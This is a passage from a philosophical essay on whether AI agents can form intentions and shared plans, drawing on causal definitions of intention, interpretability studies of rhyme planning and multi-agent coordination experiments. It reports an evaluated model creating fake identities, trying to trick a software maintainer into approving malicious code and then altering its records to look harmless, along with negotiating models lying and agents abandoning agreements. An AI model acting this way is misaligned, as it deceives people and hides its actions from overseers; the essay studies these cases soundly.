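Tiehen's argument starts from causation. Church records from Murcia in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the local church had held prayers for it within the past month. This correlation alone doesn't show whether the prayers brought the rain, or whether droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that no system can learn causal relations from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions,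 and that standard deep-learning models start with none. Tiehen adds that a theory of mind is a causal theory, with clauses such as "belief and desire combine to cause action", so a system that doesn't understand causes doesn't understand beliefs or intentions either. On the account he favours, such a system can't assert that it's raining, because a speaker who asserts this has to intend the hearer to believe it by recognising that very intention.

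For joint action, this argument affects Bratman's second condition more than his first. An agent with no concept of intention might still intend to write a budget, but it couldn't intend that the report come about *by way of the researcher's intention*, as interlocking requires.

The weakest premise is Pearl's, which Tiehen takes for granted while acknowledging that it is controversial. The text that developers use for training includes reports of experiments, instructions for repairs and long arguments about what caused what, so it isn't much like a table of rainy days and prayers. Developers also train many recent systems by letting them act and learn from the results, which is closer to intervening than to watching. Pearl might reply that none of this supplies the causal assumptions a learner needs at the start, but the claim that those assumptions can't be learned then needs a further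 argument.

Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of theory of mind. In one test, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly said that Alice would look in the original folder. Winnie Street and colleagues also tested nested mental states, such as what one person knows that another believes that a third wants, to six levels. They found that GPT-4 answered 93% of these questions correctly and people 82%. Tiehen's explanation is that the models have learned how words such as "believe" and "want" go together in text, without representing the states that the words stand for. That could be right, and high scores can't rule it out. But anyone who accepts it on these grounds should say what evidence would count against it.

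### Reading intentions off behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs, desires and intentions that best explain and predict its behaviour. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts this view to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He calls theories of this kind "shallow" because they make no claims about what is inside the system. "Deep" theories require internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour in the right way.

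Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was also in Berdychiv. It also worked out where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, got married. The only practical way to predict these answers is to treat ChatGPT as believing that Balzac married in Berdychiv. So on a shallow theory it does believe this, along with millions of other things.

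Beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, so Frankish also has to identify a desire. He sees no basis for saying that ChatGPT wants to inform or help anyone, because it has no needs that communication would serve. He concludes that its only desire is to play what he calls the "chat game", which requires replies that are cooperative by human standards. Similarly, a chess computer wants only to play chess. If he is right, the reply "I'll do the budget" is a good move in the game and has no bearing on what happens on Friday.

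This argument applies better to chatbots than to AI agents. Frankish's reason for not saying that people, too, are only playing the chat game is that what they say connects systematically with what they do apart from speaking. The agent in version B also does more than chat. On Wednesday it opens the accounts, copies figures into a table and corrects the total. "It intends to finish the budget" predicts these actions better than "it wants to give suitable replies".

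Frankish could say that opening a file is just another move in the game, since the model only writes a request and other software opens the file. But then the game includes finishing the budget, and it's hard to see how wanting to play it differs from aiming to finish the budget.

A harder problem is that interpretationism may make mental states too easy to have. Frankish follows Daniel Dennett in allowing that even a thermostat has a very simple desire and belief. He also follows Dennett's rule against ascribing more than prediction requires. By that rule, we should say that an agent *intends* to finish the budget, and not just that it *aims* to, only if this helps us predict something more, for instance that it will turn down a conflicting task on Thursday. Someone with a deep theory will say that even perfect prediction doesn't settle whether the agent has the right kind of state.

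Cappelen and Dever also start from what systems visibly do, though they say they aren't functionalists (people who define mental states by their causal roles). They take ordinary observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, add assumptions about how mental states come in networks, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. The weak point is the first step. The matching observation in version B would be that the agent *agreed* to do the budget. A sceptic will say that the researcher observed only a sentence of agreement. Cappelen and Dever think this kind of scepticism would apply to humans too, and the researcher has little more than sentences from her colleague on Monday. But she knows he is human, and humans who say such things usually have intentions.

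They also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a capacity is missing. Children give irrelevant answers and walk away in the middle of conversations, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Likewise, abandoning the budget on Thursday doesn't by itself show that the agent had no intention on Monday, since people abandon things too. But the planning theory limits this defence. Resistance to reconsideration is part of what an intention is, so a state that lapsed whenever a new message arrived wouldn't be an intention, even a poorly kept one.

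### A causal definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test on actual systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

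Formally, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy (a rule for choosing actions given what it observes) and $\hat{\pi}$ another policy it could have followed. A setting $e$ is one way that everything outside the agent's control could turn out, and $U$ is how good the result is for the agent. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of $O$ in setting $e$ if:

1. there is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $O$, with a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$ for each variable $Y$ in it, and $e$ is among the settings for $O$;
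2. for some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}|\mathbf{W}}\big];$$

3. no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

The left side is what the agent can expect from its actual policy. The right side is what it could expect from the alternative policy if, in the chosen settings, each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ still took the value the actual policy would have given it. $\mathbf{W}$ is the collection of those sets of settings. The third clause excludes side-effects.

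Suppose the agent in version B emails the finance office for the accounts, which interrupts a clerk. Getting the accounts is worth $1$ and sending the email is worth $-0.1$, so emailing yields $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and not emailing yields $0$. If the accounts were going to arrive anyway, not emailing would yield $1$. Since $0.9 \le 1$, the agent intends to get the accounts. If the clerk were going to be interrupted anyway, not emailing would still yield $0$. Since $0.9 > 0$, the agent doesn't intend to interrupt the clerk.

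This is a clear account of the intention *with which* an agent acts. Ward and colleagues distinguish this from intentions for the future, which are the main subject of the planning theory. The video games show how much the two can differ. Suppose the player has a 30% chance of hitting each target if he steers at it, and can never hit both. Steering at both yields 0.6, and steering only at the second yields 0.3. If the first target were guaranteed to be hit in just those cases where he would have hit it, steering only at the second would yield $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$, as good as steering at both. On this account, he therefore intentionally causes the hit on the first target in those cases, and by the same reasoning he intentionally causes the hits on the second. Bratman accepts that the hit is intentional, but not that the player *intended* it, because no plan of his settled on either target.

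Ward and colleagues claim to capture commitment, arguing that an agent that chooses a policy thereby commits its future decisions. This is a weak kind of commitment, because an agent whose policy is to work on a budget unless something slightly more interesting comes up would also count as committed.

Ward and colleagues use a behavioural version of their definition, which they can apply without knowing what a system values. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. They told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but continued if the user had said "apple". By this test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana".

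Another example is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that naming it may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

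The behavioural test has been proved to agree with the formal definition only for systems that are "robustly optimal", meaning that they do the best thing under every possible intervention, and that change their policy only for a strict gain. Ward and colleagues think that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but they grant that it is unclear how far this is true of language models, and their case depends on this premise most. Anything that adapts may also count as having an intention under the test, including a thermostat, which stops heating when the room is already warm. A few exchanges with a model from 2023 illustrate the method but don't show how consistently any current agent would pass.

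### Three places to look

An AI agent's commitment to do the budget might be in any of three places. The first is the weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training. These stay the same while the agent works, and every instance of the model shares them. The second is the model's internal activity as it produces each word. Software usually keeps some of this activity for later steps of the same instance, but it is normally gone once the instance ends. The third is the written plan, either in the conversation or in a saved note that software puts into a later context window.

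If an AI system agrees to a plan on Monday and nobody retrains the model, the agreement can't be stored in its weights. The weights could still hold something more general, such as a tendency to stick to plans.

**Settling.** When the colleague in version A agrees to do the budget, he stops asking whether to do it and starts asking how. On Monday the agent writes that it will do the budget, then lists the figures it needs. The sentence saying it will do the budget seems to mark the point where the question was settled. But at each later step, the model responds to everything in its context window, and the sentence is only part of that. If anything has settled the matter, it is the sentence together with the model's tendency to follow it.

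*Plans, Planning, and Intention (2026)*, a conference abstract, questions whether settling is as central to planning as Bratman claims. It argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system makes choices, observes the outcomes and adjusts when they differ from its predictions, casts doubt on the claim that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. If that's right about people, an AI agent that keeps adjusting may be no less capable of intending than they are. But it would also mean that the planning theory describes people less well than it seems to, which is a lot to concede for an argument about machines.

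Older AI agents are an easier case. In "belief-desire-intention" software, which was inspired by Bratman, an intention is a commitment that programmers can point to, because they usually implement it as a stored plan. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) treats this framework as a useful tool for structuring agents built on language models, but says it's relatively clear that the models don't have beliefs or desires in the human sense. Calling a stored plan an intention doesn't make it one, but a program that reconsiders its plan only with cause has at least one of the marks of intention.

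To hold an intention, an AI agent would need to resist reconsidering its plan for minor reasons, yet drop it when it becomes impossible or pointless. A theatregoer who keeps to her plan when the tickets cost more than she expected should still drop it if she can't get in. Similarly, an agent preparing a grant budget should carry on if someone mentions a slightly more useful table it could make instead, but stop if the funder cancels the grant.

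Bratman thinks that whether people reconsider their intentions is mostly a matter of habit. An AI agent's habit of sticking to its intentions would be in its weights, and the intentions themselves would be in the text it processes.

Success at a long task is only indirect evidence that an agent keeps to a goal. An agent might finish because its instructions repeat the goal at every step, or fail because it can't use a spreadsheet. To measure how well agents keep to a goal, researchers would have to hold ability constant and vary the temptation to do something else. According to Fourie, in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber-security skills of Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. The model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it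 altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It kept going when it met resistance and changed its methods, which suggests that it was keeping to a goal, but we can't tell from a single case how often this happens or whether the model would have stopped for a good reason.

**Consistency.** A planner's plans should all be able to succeed together, and this is probably where AI agents are weakest. Shea (2026) says in *Representation and Agency* that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked the need for consistency and unity of purpose, and that engineers will have to build it in through design or training. A person who plans both a visit and budget work for Thursday will usually notice the clash, because she can bring both plans to mind together. An agent can notice a clash between two plans in the same context window. But if one instance has promised the researcher all of Thursday's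 work and another has promised it to somebody else, nothing records both promises unless the software keeps a shared file. If the second of the two explanations of the C-4 example is correct, a system whose aims shift when one sentence in the request changes also has less unity than a planner needs.

AI agents do best at finding means to an end. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, got the user to say it, and then went back to "banana". Chai and Railton say that current AI agents form and evaluate sub-goals. In such cases the agent usually writes out the means in text that anyone can read.

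Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to output its "internal reasoning", but the text it produced is still behaviour. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms, and treats what models report about themselves as weak evidence about the last two.

### Planning inside the model

The clearest internal evidence comes from rhymes. Researchers give a model the first line of a couplet, ending in "fright", for example, and the model writes a second line ending in "night". Had the model already selected "night" by the end of the first line, or did it select a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second?

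*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for judging whether a model has planned a rhyme. The weaker standard is met if researchers can predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity much better at some point than at other points. The stricter standard is met if they replace the activity at that point with activity from a run that was heading for a different rhyme, and the output changes to the new rhyme. The stricter standard matters for intentions because an intention guides action, and a model's internal activity may contain information that the model never uses.

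*What's the plan?* (2026) also separates two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme before reaching it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose words that lead up to the rhyme. The study covered 23 openly available models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took the average difference between a model's internal activity for two rhymes and used it to push the model from one rhyme towards the other. This worked in every model, and it changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

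*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a more mixed result for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The largest model in this comparison, with 14 billion parameters, completed couplets with a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels were enough. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the features that encoded the rhyme changed both the final word and the words before it, but the study found no strong backward planning. These findings may be compatible, since the earlier words can change without doing much to prepare for the rhyme. If so, these models have something like a goal, but are less good at choosing the words that lead to it.

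A rhyme is only a few words away, and reaching it doesn't require resisting temptation. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) applies the same two methods, reading out and intervening, to sub-goals, which are closer to what the planning theory describes because they are means to something else. Another language model judged whether the results matched the intended sub-goal, and the researchers spot-checked its judgements by hand.

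Even a state that passes the stricter standard might not be an intention. Developers train language models to predict text, so a state that encodes "night" at the end of the first line could be a forecast of how the poem will go. For a system whose forecasts produce the text, a forecast and a decision have much the same effects. In the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher discusses whether language models have internal representations that resemble intentions rather than beliefs, including whether they have a directive function. One way to tell a forecast from a decision would be to see what the model does after it produces a word that makes the rhyme awkward. A model that is forecasting should revise its forecast, while one that is planning should look for another way to reach the rhyme.

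*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests that a language model can infer what the writer of a text is probably like, and that its representation of that writer can shape the text as a writer's communicative intentions would. But the model may not have those intentions itself, just as a novelist can let a murderer's plans guide what she writes without intending to kill anyone.

Internal evidence is necessary on a deep theory of intention but not on a shallow one, which treats having an intention as a matter of how a system behaves. Cappelen and Dever deny that looking at a model's internal mechanisms can reveal its mental states at all. A shallow theorist should still want to know whether the behaviour would stay the same if the wording changed, and internal measurements may be a quicker way to find out than trying every wording. The rhyme experiments concern activity within one piece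 of writing, so they don't show anything that could last for days.

### The note and the diary

Only a note that the agent will write the five-page budget by Friday lasts from Monday to Wednesday. Wednesday's instance reads the note and starts work. The note could be the agent's intention, or only a record of an intention that ended with Monday's instance.

A woman forgets each night what she decided the day before, and reads her diary every morning. On Wednesday she finds the entry "Budget for the grant by Friday, as agreed." She might read it only as a record of what she once decided, and ask herself whether it's still a good idea. Or she might treat the question as closed and start looking for the accounts, in which case the same entry does for her what a remembered intention does for other people.

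A diary entry can't be an intention by itself. If someone forged an entry in a woman's diary that said "Visit the dentist on Thursday", she might well go, but it would be strange to say that she had intended to go before she read it. Her intention depends on both the entry and her habit of treating her own entries as settled. The same seems true of an AI agent that keeps notes. The note supplies the content, and the model's weights may supply the habit. Whether "I" in the agent's reply refers to the note or the weights is a separate question.

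It's less clear whether the agent still has the intention on Tuesday, when no instance is running. People keep their intentions while they sleep, so a pause alone shouldn't matter. But the woman will wake up and reach for her diary without anyone's help, whereas the agent will read its note only if a person or scheduled software starts a new instance and gives it the note. If software is set to do that on Wednesday morning, the arrangement as a whole is disposed to get the budget done, and it seems fairly reasonable to say that the agent still intends to do it. If the restart depends on the researcher remembering to open the program, the commitment that lasts through Tuesday looks more like hers than the agent's.

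Besides her diary, the woman has her handwriting, her older memories and a sense of what she would be likely to agree to, so a forged entry might puzzle her. An instance that reads a note often has little to check it against. Suppose the researcher opens the agent's notes on Tuesday and changes five pages to three. Wednesday's instance plans a three-page budget, which fits perfectly with the researcher's seven pages of results. She has written her partner's subplan herself, instead of bargaining with it or tricking it in the way she might have tricked her colleague.

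## Whether the plans of AI partners mesh

We learn little about meshing from an agent whose notes the researcher has rewritten, and would learn more if the partners could make their plans fit by themselves. Computer programs did this decades before anyone built agents on language models, because researchers had defined joint intention and then written software to satisfy the definition.

### Software built to a definition

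The best-known definition comes from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who started with a single agent. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), they worked out when an agent may drop a goal. They offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents, and claimed only that the principles approximate a theory of human action.

The computer scientist Peter Stone gives a short version in his lecture slides. An agent has a *persistent goal* to achieve $p$, relative to a reason $q$, if $p$ isn't true yet, the agent wants it to be true, and the agent will keep wanting this unless $p$ comes true, $p$ becomes impossible or $q$ stops being true. For the grant report, $p$ might be "the budget is finished" and $q$ "the funder is still taking applications". An intention is a persistent goal to do something, together with the belief, throughout the action, that one is doing it.

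Plans are harder to mesh in a team. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but they aren't a team. Drivers in a convoy have decided to go somewhere together, and the group seems to act more like a single agent. In the simplest convoy, A and B are driving home, and A leads until B knows the way.

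Suppose A and B each have the persistent goal of driving home like this, and each knows that the other has it. Stone lists something like this as the weak proposal for what a joint intention is. A then passes a petrol station near B's house, concludes that B knows the way from there, and turns off. But B has only ever reached that station from the other side, and is now lost. A hasn't broken any rule, since an agent may drop a goal it believes it has achieved.

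A stronger proposal adds that their knowledge of each other's intentions has to last until both know that the drive is over. This requirement is too strong, because one of them will usually find out first. If A's engine fails, A knows at once that they can't go on and stops intending to lead, but B doesn't know yet. The stronger proposal then implies that they never had a joint intention.

Cohen and Levesque's solution is to weaken what has to last. Each member $x$ of the team keeps what they call a weak achievement goal:

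$$\mathrm{WAG}_x(p)\;=\;\mathrm{Goal}_x(p)\;\lor\;\big(\mathrm{Bel}_x(s)\wedge \mathrm{Goal}_x(\mathrm{MB}(s))\big)$$

Here $s$ is any one of three things: that $p$ is already true, that $p$ is impossible, or that $p$ is irrelevant because $q$ no longer holds. $\mathrm{MB}(s)$ means that the team mutually believes $s$: each member believes it, believes that the others do, and so on. So either $x$ still wants $p$, or $x$ believes that there is nothing left to do and has the goal of letting the whole team know, which makes the four cases in Stone's slides. A team then has a *joint persistent goal* to achieve $p$, relative to $q$, if:

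1. they mutually believe that $p$ isn't true yet;
2. they mutually know that each of them wants $p$ to become true;
3. until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, impossible or irrelevant, they go on mutually believing that each of them has at least a weak achievement goal for $p$.

The third clause changes what happens at the petrol station. A can still conclude privately that B knows the way, but A now has the new goal of making B aware of this too. So A slows down and signals. B shakes his head, and the convoy carries on. If the engine fails, A has to let B know that they can't continue. If B decides on the road to spend the night at a friend's house, there is no longer a reason for the convoy, and B has to tell A, who would otherwise keep driving as if B were following.

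Levesque (1990), in *On Acting Together*, emphasises that the theory usefully predicts what kinds of communication a team will often need. According to *Collaborating on Referring Expressions*, Cohen and Levesque also used it to explain why people acting together keep confirming things to each other. Bratman can get a similar result from mutual responsiveness, but a programmer can use this definition to determine exactly when a message is due. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) records that Milind Tambe took joint intentions as the basic building block of teamwork in software. Tambe (1997) retells the convoy example and says that writers on teamwork often fail to distinguish it from simple coordination.

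A joint persistent goal keeps partners together but leaves most of their plan open. A and B could satisfy all three clauses and still head for different motorways. SharedPlans, a theory that Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus published in 1996, covers the plan itself. In an earlier version by Grosz and Candace Sidner, partners share a plan when they hold the right collection of beliefs and intentions about the actions in it. Grosz and Kraus add a commitment to the joint activity, and they allow for partners who don't yet know how to carry out every step, or who contract a step out. The researcher and her colleague are in this position on Monday, when they have settled who writes what but not how many pages each will get. Grosz and Kraus say that their theory has the features that Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity requires. *A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative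 Task-Oriented Dialogues* (1994) describes how partners can add to such a plan. One partner proposes an addition, the other evaluates it, and they modify it if necessary. They have to resolve conflicting beliefs immediately, since otherwise each would build a different plan.

These programs show that partners can make their subplans mesh just by keeping a record of what they have agreed, comparing it with what they find, and sending a message when the two differ. But the programmer has decided in advance which entries in the record count as goals and beliefs, so whether the partners intend anything is as open a question as it was for a single agent with a stored plan.

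The definition may be too strict for people. Suppose the colleague hears on Wednesday that the funder has cancelled the grant, but is too embarrassed to tell anyone. On a strict reading of the third clause, he and the researcher never had a joint persistent goal, even on Monday. It seems more natural to say that he shared the intention and then treated his partner badly.

### A game with a common supply

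Nobody has written these clauses into a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether two such models will keep each other informed and make their plans fit. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested this with a four-round game. Two agents each have private projects that require different mixes of resources. One project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Both agents buy from the same limited supply. Each can send the other up to five messages, and then each submits its purchases without seeing the other's. If together they ask for more of any resource than there is, neither scores anything in that round.

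If the supply of a resource is $S$ and the agents buy $a$ and $b$ units of it, their purchases mesh only if

$$a + b \le S$$

for every resource. This has the same form as the ten-page limit on the grant report. The share of rounds in which a pair "overdraws" is therefore quite a direct measure of how often their final subplans fail to mesh. Yao and colleagues also measured how close each pair came to the highest joint score, which is a separate question.

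The models were Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. They played 720 games, some against copies of themselves and some against each other, with three levels of conflict between the agents' projects. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model could solve alone on the first attempt when given all the information, so a pair's failure couldn't be explained by the puzzle being too hard for either model.

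Pairs overdrew in 15.7% of rounds overall, in 24.7% where the projects conflicted most, and in 6.9% where each agent could have had its own best result. Talking made a large difference. At the highest level of conflict, pairs of two copies of one model avoided overdrawing in 69.5% of rounds when they could talk and in only 21.8% when they couldn't. Pairs also corrected obvious mistakes, scoring something in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdraw. The claim in the paper's summary that pairs "consistently fail" to reach the best joint result seems a little harsh, since they reached it at least once in 81.7% of games, though not reliably.

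In half of the conditions, the software wiped one agent's context after each round, so only its partner kept the history of earlier rounds. The researcher whose agent starts Wednesday as a new instance without notes is in roughly the same position as that partner. With the wiping, GPT-5 mini and Qwen reached the best joint result less often, by 6.3 and 7.7 percentage points. Claude did slightly better than without it, perhaps because it tended to use all of its messages. Losing the shared history did less damage than one might expect, although in this game the partners could explain everything again in a few lines.

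### Three places where a joint plan can fail

*When Plans Collide* takes three stages of joint planning from Bratman. Agents have to learn what they need to know about each other (mutual responsiveness), settle on one joint plan instead of two parallel ones, and act on it. It reports a breakdown at each stage: agents disclose too little, accept proposals that nobody had the information to make, and abandon plans they agreed to.

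Its description of the game matches the one in the ICML listing of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* almost word for word. In both, two agents allocate shared resources to private projects over several rounds, and models find the best solution alone but not in pairs. The two papers very probably report on the same game, and perhaps on the same set of matches, so counting them as two independent findings would be a mistake. The detailed numbers in *Talk is Cheap* still help in judging the three stages.

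Disclosing the partners' projects to each other solved only part of the problem. Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen could read each other's projects from the start. The pair overdrew in 8.1% of rounds instead of 12.3%, but did not reach the best joint result more often (50.0% against 52.9%).

At the second stage, agents tended to keep the first plan that worked. After a mediocre round without overdrawing, pairs repeated exactly the same purchases 29.2% of the time. For GPT-5 mini and Qwen, this figure rose from 23.1% to 46.7% when they had full information, which suggests that they weren't repeating plans out of uncertainty about each other. Pairs also rarely took turns. If only one agent can do well in a round, an obvious solution is for the other to do well in the next, but the higher score switched from one agent to the other between consecutive rounds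 only 16.3% of the time.

It isn't clear that accepting a first proposal counts against a shared intention. Yao and colleagues point out that people also do this if the proposal is good enough. Two coworkers who divide ten pages equally without asking who needs more have still planned together, though lazily.

Failures at the third stage matter more, because the agents agree in words and then do something else. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label what went wrong in the transcripts. It found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds in which a pair overdrew. Human readers checked 40 rounds and agreed only moderately with most of its labels, so these numbers are rough. With full information, the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%.

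Yao and colleagues read the transcripts by hand and saw this happen in two ways. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then worked out a purchase from scratch in its private notes without mentioning the proposal. At other times the partner accepted the agent's plan, but the agent then switched to a purchase that would earn it more.

In the first kind of case, the agreement was still in the conversation, but it no longer constrained what the agent did. The agent resembles the woman who reads her diary only as a record of what she once decided, and it's doubtful that it had the kind of intention planning requires. The second kind of case could be plain defection. A person who breaks a deal because a better one has come up may well have intended to keep it. Yao and colleagues favour an explanation in terms of common ground, which is what partners in a conversation take each other to have understood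 and accepted so far, but they grant that they haven't separated failures of common ground from rational defection.

Another problem with using this game to test for shared intentions is that each agent earns points for its own projects. Where these projects conflict most, the agents are much like rival customers in a shop with low stock, who may have good reasons to avoid a collision without intending to do anything together.

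### Half a map each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the partners a single goal. Two agents have to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each has a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, but together the copies show the whole maze. The agents have 50 turns and must agree on every move, in whatever words they like. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the pair ends up $b$ steps from the goal, its score is $(a-b)/a$. For example, a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

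Each of the 32 models in the study attempted mazes alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and together with a copy of itself. The second condition separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of doing so with a partner. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and around a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. But nearly all the models did reliably worse in a pair than alone, and some small models trained to imitate larger ones did especially badly.

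One conversation between two copies of xAI's Grok 3 shows how this can happen. The first agent gave each square's position as row, then column, without saying so, while the second used column, then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are written the same way in both systems, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first replied that its own map showed a path there but accepted the correction. The two then ruled out an open square and agreed to move into a wall.

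These agents' plans didn't mesh because they were about different squares, although the agents responded and deferred to each other and agreed on each move. Sue and Jake made a similar mistake about where to start painting the house, but they still seemed to be painting it together. Disturbingly, the first agent noticed the conflict and apologised instead of asking how it had arisen.

Davidson and colleagues closed much of the gap by having a stronger model play the first few turns before a weaker one took over. This suggests that much depends on establishing common ground early, such as how to name the squares, and that a weaker model can often follow a convention it would have failed to set up. The models date from 2025 or earlier (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are among the most capable), so newer ones may do better. People might also do worse with half a map and a partner than alone with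 the whole map.

Agents may also cooperate less well than they could. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents 400 puzzles in which the partners had different views or different tools, and the pairs solved 60.5% of them. When the researchers added instructions for repairing common failures, without changing the model, the pairs solved 70.5% of another 200 puzzles. Without the instructions, agents repeated strategies that had already failed. They also tended to comply too readily, whereas people in such tasks tend to assume that their partner sees what they see. GPT-4o is an old model, so its success rate is weak evidence about current systems.

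### Adding the partner's perspective

If partners fail because they don't take account of each other's point of view, making them consider it should help. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PieArena*, using cases from a business-school negotiation course. In one case, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate several terms of a job offer. Each cares more about some terms than others, so both can gain by trading. The measure is their combined gain, on a normalised scale. Each model negotiated 20 times against a copy of itself, with and without an added module that Zhu and colleagues call a "shared-intentionality" harness. The module makes the agent track what the other side seems to want and plan its goals and tactics for each round. For comparison, 23 pairs of students negotiated the same case.

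| Pair | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |
| Students | 0.874 | |

Without the module, the last three models did significantly worse than the students, but no model did once it had the module. GPT-5 was already better than the students, and the module did not measurably improve its results. Students also negotiated directly with AI agents, and more than nine in ten of those sessions ended in a deal.

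The module combines perspective-taking with strategic planning, so we can't tell which of the two was responsible for the result. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that knowing the partner's preferences is enough. Agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, 100 times in each condition. A seller given a ranked list of what the buyer wanted took it into account early and accurately. But it then mostly gave the buyer those things without asking for anything in return, and ended up worse off than a seller without the list. The joint gain was slightly larger when both sides had such lists. Making agents state before every offer what they would give and what they wanted for it didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

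An agent that always gives way would be a serious problem for a sales department. In a joint project the fault is harder to judge, since a partner who accommodates the other is doing part of what Bratman asks. But a shared intention is also supposed to support bargaining, and an agent that always gives way isn't bargaining. If the researcher asks for seven pages and the agent immediately offers to cut the budget to three, their subplans mesh, but the report may end up with a budget that nobody can use.

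The name of the module in *PieArena* also overstates what the experiment can show. A recruiter and a candidate are still bargaining about *whether* to do something together. They can also reach an excellent deal dishonestly, just as the researcher who invented a three-page limit for budgets would have got a tidy joint plan by doing so. The rate at which models lied in these negotiations ranged from under 10% for some of xAI's models to about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

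### Coordinating without knowing of a partner

In all of these experiments, the agents knew that they had a partner. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the instructions never mentioned other agents. Four copies of a model each received a short arithmetic task and a store where they could save numbers under a name and look them up later. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents used the same one, and two of the tasks were halves of one problem.

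In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by another sum, $C_A$, without having the number it came from. Another agent had that number, 659838, whose digits add up to 39, but lacked the first one. Each saved its own half under the name used in the task, looked at the store again, found the half it was missing, and gave the correct answer:

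$$34 \times 39 = 1326.$$

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs, and a second researcher who rebuilt the experiment from a written description got the same result. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash never did so in 100 runs of the original version, mainly because that model never saved its half.

Coordination between the GPT-6 Astra agents depended on sharing information through a common store and on being told to check it again. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one, the number of runs in which both agents got the right answer fell from 49 to 0 out of 50 in the original version, and from 47 to 0 in the rebuilt one. When they instead deleted the half-sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions, the agents read each other's entries in only 1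 of 50 runs in each version. In the other runs, they looked at the store only once, while it was still empty.

The agents coordinated in the sense that each used what another had left behind. Abrahamsson and colleagues say that nothing they measured establishes that the agents intended to coordinate. They point out that agents saved their results equally often whether the store was shared or private, as one would expect if each agent were keeping notes for itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had, and so an agent that hoped others would read its results would also have saved them equally often in both.

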